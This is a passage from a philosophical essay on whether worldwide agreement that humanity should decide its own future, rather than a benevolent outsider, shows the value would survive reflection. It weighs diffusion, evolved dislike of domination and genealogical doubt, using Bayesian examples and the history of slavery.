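How much confidence wide agreement should give us depends on why people agree. If ten people separately work out a difficult sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is right. If one of them did the sum and the rest copied, the other nine answers add no evidence. Kelly also imagines a man who frames a butler for a crime. The man learns nothing from everyone now thinking the butler is guilty, because he made them think so. Europeans who take comfort from the worldwide popularity of self-determination are in a slightly similar position, to the extent that European schools and treaties spread the idea.

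Kelly adds that once someone describes a plausible rival explanation, the agreement supports the original hypothesis less, even if nobody has found evidence for the rival. Anyone who argues from agreement therefore has to compare stability on reflection with everything else that could have produced the same agreement.

### Galton's problem

The most obvious rival explanation is diffusion. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute. He had found that certain customs tended to occur together. For example, where a husband lived with his wife's family, he and his in-laws often made a show of avoiding each other. Tylor thought such patterns revealed general laws of social development. At the meeting, Francis Galton asked how many of the peoples were independent cases, since some might have copied the customs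 from one another or inherited them from common ancestors. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. Choosing cases that are far apart partly solves it. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White selected 186 societies with few close neighbours or relatives among them.

Nobody could find 186 independent traditions of thought about who should govern humanity. Judaism, Christianity and Islam share the story of Adam, so their agreement about God's trust in humans counts for less than agreement among three independent traditions would. Buddhism reached China about two thousand years ago, and Chinese Buddhists, Confucians and Daoists have been reading one another ever since. Many of the modern thinkers who found self-government in their own scriptures, including Iqbal and Ambedkar, had studied in the West. The anticolonial movements changed the idea of self-determination a great deal but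 still expressed it partly in European terms.

Diffusion doesn't explain everything, because people are selective about what they borrow. Japan adopted a constitution and railways from the West, but only about 1% of Japanese people are Christian. India kept elections after independence but dropped the British crown. Kelly similarly argues that even if people first get a religious belief from a common source, each of them could later abandon it, so the fact that many don't may need explaining. How much this fact shows depends on how critically they hold the belief. A schoolboy who copies an answer early in an exam may hand it in at the end without ever having checked it.

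### A shared dislike of bosses

People everywhere might also agree because they share the same evolved feelings. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay roughly equal because they actively enforce equality. If a man boasts or starts giving orders, the others make fun of him, ignore him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rank and file join together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He thought humans inherited both a wish to dominate and a dislike of being dominated from ancestors they share with chimpanzees.

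If Boehm is right, people in unconnected cultures might object to the benevolent outsider simply because it would be in charge of them. Kelly compares a world where everyone is born believing in God with one where everyone comes to believe through experience. He thinks universal belief would be better evidence for God's existence in the second world, because in the first world evolution might have produced the belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. An inborn dislike of bosses would weaken the argument from agreement in the same way.

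An evolutionary origin wouldn't show that people would lose their dislike of being dominated on reflection. Evolution also gave parents a special love for their own children, and few give it up after reading about its origins. Boehm's theory has trouble predicting universal agreement, because it includes a tendency to submit, and most people who lived in the last few thousand years had chiefs or kings.

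Experience of bad rulers is a simpler explanation. Mencius could point to the last Shang king, and Augustine to Nero. People in any tradition with a long historical record have good reason to distrust unchecked power, and careful thought would probably strengthen that distrust. But people who object to the outsider for this reason value self-determination as protection, so their agreement would not satisfy the first premise.

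Finally, people may only seem to agree. Kelly discusses Mark Johnston's suggestion that "God" works more like a title than a name. If so, Christians and Muslims who sincerely say that God exists may not believe the same thing. "Humanity should decide its own future" is vague enough to have the same problem. Mawdudi could have accepted it and meant that believers should apply God's law. Xi Jinping says something close to it and means that governments should decide, while a Swedish voter might be thinking of a world parliament.

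### Putting numbers on agreement

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose six traditions all value collective self-determination. Before learning this, someone thinks it equally likely that the value is stable on reflection and that it isn't, so her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a tradition is twice as likely to agree if the value is stable as if it isn't. According to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities,

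new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the value is stable ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Each independent agreement therefore doubles the odds. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| What lies behind the six answers | Calculation | Odds that the value is stable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All six traditions agree independently** | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
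| **All agree, but borrowing leaves two independent sources** | 2 × 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| **A shared bias would make all six agree either way** | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| **Five agree independently and one disagrees** | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ⅓ | about 11 to 1 | 91% |

The last row uses an assumed 80 per cent chance that each tradition agrees if the value is stable, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. Disagreement is three times as likely if the value is unstable (60 per cent against 20), while agreement is only twice as likely if it is stable, so one tradition's disagreement is stronger evidence than another's agreement.

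The odds also fall sharply if a shared bias is merely possible. Suppose there is one chance in ten that such a bias makes every tradition agree, whether or not the value is stable. Without the bias, each tradition is certain to agree if the value is stable and has an even chance of agreeing if it isn't. The odds are then just under 9 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. Adding traditions would hardly help, since even sixty couldn't raise the odds above 10 to 1. A researcher would learn more by investigating the bias than by surveying a seventh tradition.

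Meierding also applied Bayes' theorem to agreement, in his case the agreement among people that God exists. He concluded that the argument from agreement is inductively valid, and expected better worldwide polls to show that it is also sound. Better polls would show more accurately how many people agree, but would not reveal whether they agree because of a shared bias.

### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same values

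The calculation assumes that a value survives reflection either in everyone or in no one. But it could survive in some people and not in others, and philosophers disagree about how likely that is.

David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He thought that valuing something means wanting to want it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. To apply his test to the benevolent outsider, people would have to imagine ordinary life under it in detail, including what they would tell their children about who decides things. Lewis left open whether everyone who did this would end up with the same values.

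Michael Smith was more optimistic. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, he thought, there would be no such reasons. He was encouraged by past debates over slavery and democracy, in which moral argument had overcome deep disagreement.

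Sharon Street denies that rationality guarantees agreement after reflection. In her view, reflection can only test a person's values against their other values, so people who start with different values may end with different ones. She has described an imaginary Caligula who values torture above all else and whose values are perfectly consistent, so thinking more clearly would not make him kinder. Most humans do start with similar values because evolution shaped them all, but reason does not require them to.

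Careful thinkers from a handful of cultures could show what everyone would conclude if Smith is right, but mainly what people with similar starting points would conclude if Street is right. On Street's view, a deep and nearly universal dislike of being dominated would be one of the values from which people begin, so it would have a good chance of surviving reflection. Boehm's theory would then be more a reason to expect the value to survive reflection than an alternative to that conclusion.

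In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether humanity will eventually agree on what makes the future good, and give several reasons not to infer too much from current agreement. The essay was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They accept that people with very different worldviews now value health, wealth and autonomy. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without sharing an ultimate goal. Once technology makes them plentiful, the agreement may break down. The benevolent outsider case raises the same problem, since it leaves only intrinsic value to agree on.

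People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far. The Forethought essay compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are close, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. AI advisers might let people reflect far more than they can now, but many might choose advisers that share their worldview, or ignore advice that seemed alien.

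MacAskill and Moorhouse require much more agreement than the argument here needs. They think only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so people would have to agree on very precise questions, such as which experiences are most valuable. People could disagree about all of that and still value collective self-determination after reflection. The essay's point about usefulness is harder to answer because it challenges the assumption that people value self-determination for itself.

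### The same rule for different reasons

People can also agree on a rule without sharing the value behind it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus" in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons of their own. They would go on supporting those principles even if their own group came to power. Rawls distinguished this from a truce like that of the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other only because neither could win, and either side might have stopped if it had become strong enough.

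Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He suggested that people from different cultures could agree on what nobody should do to anyone else and still disagree about why. Thai Buddhist reformers, for example, could defend human rights because they were committed to non-violence, without adopting the Western idea of individual dignity. In the 1940s, when UNESCO was consulting thinkers from many countries about human rights, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with opposed philosophies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

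The principle that no non-human should permanently rule humanity could win support in the same way. A Muslim might accept it because God entrusted the earth to Adam's descendants, and a reader of the *Doctrine of the Mean* might accept it because humans have their own part in the order of the world. A republican would accept it because nobody should have a master. Bao Jingyan would have accepted it too, but added that humans shouldn't rule one another either. These people don't all value collective self-determination, since the Muslim would be obeying God and Bao would not have wanted humanity to plan its future at all.

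Such a consensus could survive reflection even if no single value did. If philosophers refuted the republican theory of freedom, the Muslim would still have a reason to refuse the outsider. But when people with incompatible doctrines reach the same rule, it can also suggest that they started from a shared feeling and found reasons for it afterwards, as Boehm's theory would lead us to expect.

Rawls's comparison with a truce suggests asking people who reject the outsider whether they would accept one that shared their religion. Some might say yes, because they object only to an outsider that would favour somebody else's way of life. These people want protection from other groups more than they want humanity to decide for itself.

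### Whether a Western origin counts against the value

Critics can reverse the argument from agreement. People who call an idea "parochial" may mean that it arose in one place or that only some cultures now hold it, and critics can use these facts as evidence that its supporters would give it up on reflection. Someone in Norway who values self-determination may start to worry that she does so only because she grew up there. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls this kind of worry "genealogical anxiety".

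Learning why we believe something often gives us no reason to doubt it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief. Doubt arises when the cause has no bearing on whether the belief is true. G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups had heard the same arguments. Cohen had chosen Oxford mostly because Europe sounded exciting, and it disturbed him to realise that he probably accepted the distinction because of that choice.

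White thinks such discoveries matter only because they draw attention to disagreement. Vavova (2016) disagrees in *Irrelevant Influences*. She argues that people brainwashed by a dictator would have reason to doubt their beliefs even if nobody disagreed with them. She imagines an experiment in which people read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients and become convinced that they do. The researchers then reveal that hidden images in a video had primed half of the participants to read the data that way. A participant can't reasonably argue that, since pets do help, she must have been in the other half, because she has to assess her chance of being wrong without relying on the belief in question.

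According to Vavova, people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She doesn't ask them to prove independently that they are reliable, since hardly any belief could pass that test. White had warned that requiring such proof would lead to a very general scepticism. So the Norwegian needs to worry only if she has good independent reason to think that Norwegians are bad judges of politics, and she doesn't have to show that they are good ones without using any of her political values.

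Cohen did have such a reason, because he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet one of them was apparently leading its students to the wrong view. The Norwegian would be in his position if she thought that growing up in China prepares people to judge who should govern just as well as growing up in Norway does, found that Chinese people who had heard the same arguments mostly rejected collective self-determination, and believed that the question has one right answer.

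The second condition is the weakest. Surveys compare people who have heard different arguments, usually about human rulers. The Confucian philosophers who know both traditions well disagree among themselves, whereas Cohen's two groups of philosophers split according to where they had studied. If Street is right, the third condition is doubtful, because Norwegians and Chinese people could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

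The Norwegian might also have independent reasons to discount some disagreement, for instance if people in China are afraid to criticise their government or rarely hear anyone defend elections. Vavova allows this kind of reply, suggesting that Cohen could have kept his confidence if Harvard students had been more likely than Oxford students to be swayed by a charismatic teacher. But the Norwegian can't dismiss Chinese people's opinions on the grounds that they undervalue self-determination, because whether they do is the point in dispute. She also has to consider that Norwegian schools praise self-government and that she has probably met few people who argue against it.

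The challenge applies equally to people who would welcome the outsider. Someone raised to believe that the wise should govern has the same reason to wonder whether he would believe it if he had grown up in Norway. A Western origin therefore gives supporters of self-determination a reason to examine the value more carefully, but not a reason to prefer the alternative.

### When nearly everyone accepted slavery

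Slavery is the clearest case of wide agreement that did not survive. In 1700 most large societies allowed slavery or something close to it. Babylonian, Roman and Islamic law had all regulated it. Korean aristocrats and Ashanti chiefs owned slaves, and several peoples in the Americas had enslaved captives before Europeans arrived. The Americas had been cut off from Africa and Eurasia for thousands of years, so these societies can't all have borrowed the practice from one another. A scholar who picked six of them and used the method above could have calculated odds of 64 to 1 that people would still accept slavery after reflection.

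His mistake would have been to rely on the surviving laws and treatises, which came mostly from people who owned slaves or could have owned them. Enslaved people had the strongest reason to object but could rarely write their objections down, although they ran away and sometimes revolted. Some free people objected too. Aristotle reports that some people thought slavery was contrary to nature and rested only on force, and in the fourth century AD the bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked slaveholders for claiming to own human beings made in God's image. The agreement was therefore never as complete as it appears from the laws, and it was strongest among those who benefited.

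Aristotle answered the critics by claiming that some people cannot deliberate well for themselves and are better off with a master who does it for them. The case for rule by a benevolent outsider is very similar, but Aristotle's argument relied on a false premise about the people to be ruled. The outsider might be wiser than humans, so the failure of his argument doesn't refute the case for the outsider. But that failure is a good reason to be suspicious when the evidence that people are content under a ruler comes mainly from the ruler's side, as most of the surviving praise of sage-kings and good emperors does.

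Today's agreement that slavery is wrong didn't arise independently in each country either. As the Forethought essay notes, many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, so counting the countries that now oppose it is a poor way to show that this opposition survives reflection. Stronger evidence is that slavery's defenders, like the racists Williams described, relied on false claims, and that hardly anyone who has heard both sides would bring slavery back.

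### Evidence that would be hard to explain away

The possible explanations for agreement about self-determination lead us to expect different results if researchers ask more precise questions.

| Explanation of the agreement | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|
| **Diffusion** | People with little exposure to Western schools and media object less to the outsider. |
| **An evolved dislike of being dominated** | People object as much to a human emperor they can't remove as to the outsider, and less to an outsider they never notice. |
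| **Experience of bad rulers** | Objections fade once people accept that the outsider will stay good. |
| **Vague questions** | Answers change a lot when researchers describe the case in detail. |
| **Stability on reflection** | People still object after hearing the best arguments for the outsider and having time to consider them. |

More than one explanation could be true, so no single result would settle the question. Even if AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent of participants would never let it make the rules. This counts somewhat against the explanation that people value self-determination because of bad rulers, but the participants had little time to think.

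Deliberative polls would give people more chance to reflect. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts, then answer the same questions again. Fishkin and his colleagues have run them in many countries. In a 2005 poll in the Chinese township of Zeguo, residents helped choose which public works to build. A deliberative poll about the benevolent outsider could include people from villages and cities, and from traditions that do and don't favour guardians.

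The strongest evidence would be if people who began with different views came to value self-determination as they learned more. Agreement at the start could come from borrowing or habit, but we would expect people to converge from different starting points if reflection supports the value. The evidence would be especially strong if the change occurred among people who had been content under a good ruler, or who had been taught that the wise should govern, because they would be giving up a view that both their upbringing and their experience favoured. If the groups moved further apart instead, Street's account would look more likely than Smith's. If most people came to accept the outsider, critics who call the value parochial would have strong evidence.

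The organisers would have to choose the reading material carefully, since a one-sided selection could give everyone the same new bias. They should also explain Boehm's theory that evolution may have given people a dislike of bosses, so that participants can ask themselves whether they still want to act on that dislike when the boss is good. If they do, the dislike will have survived at least one serious reason to doubt it.
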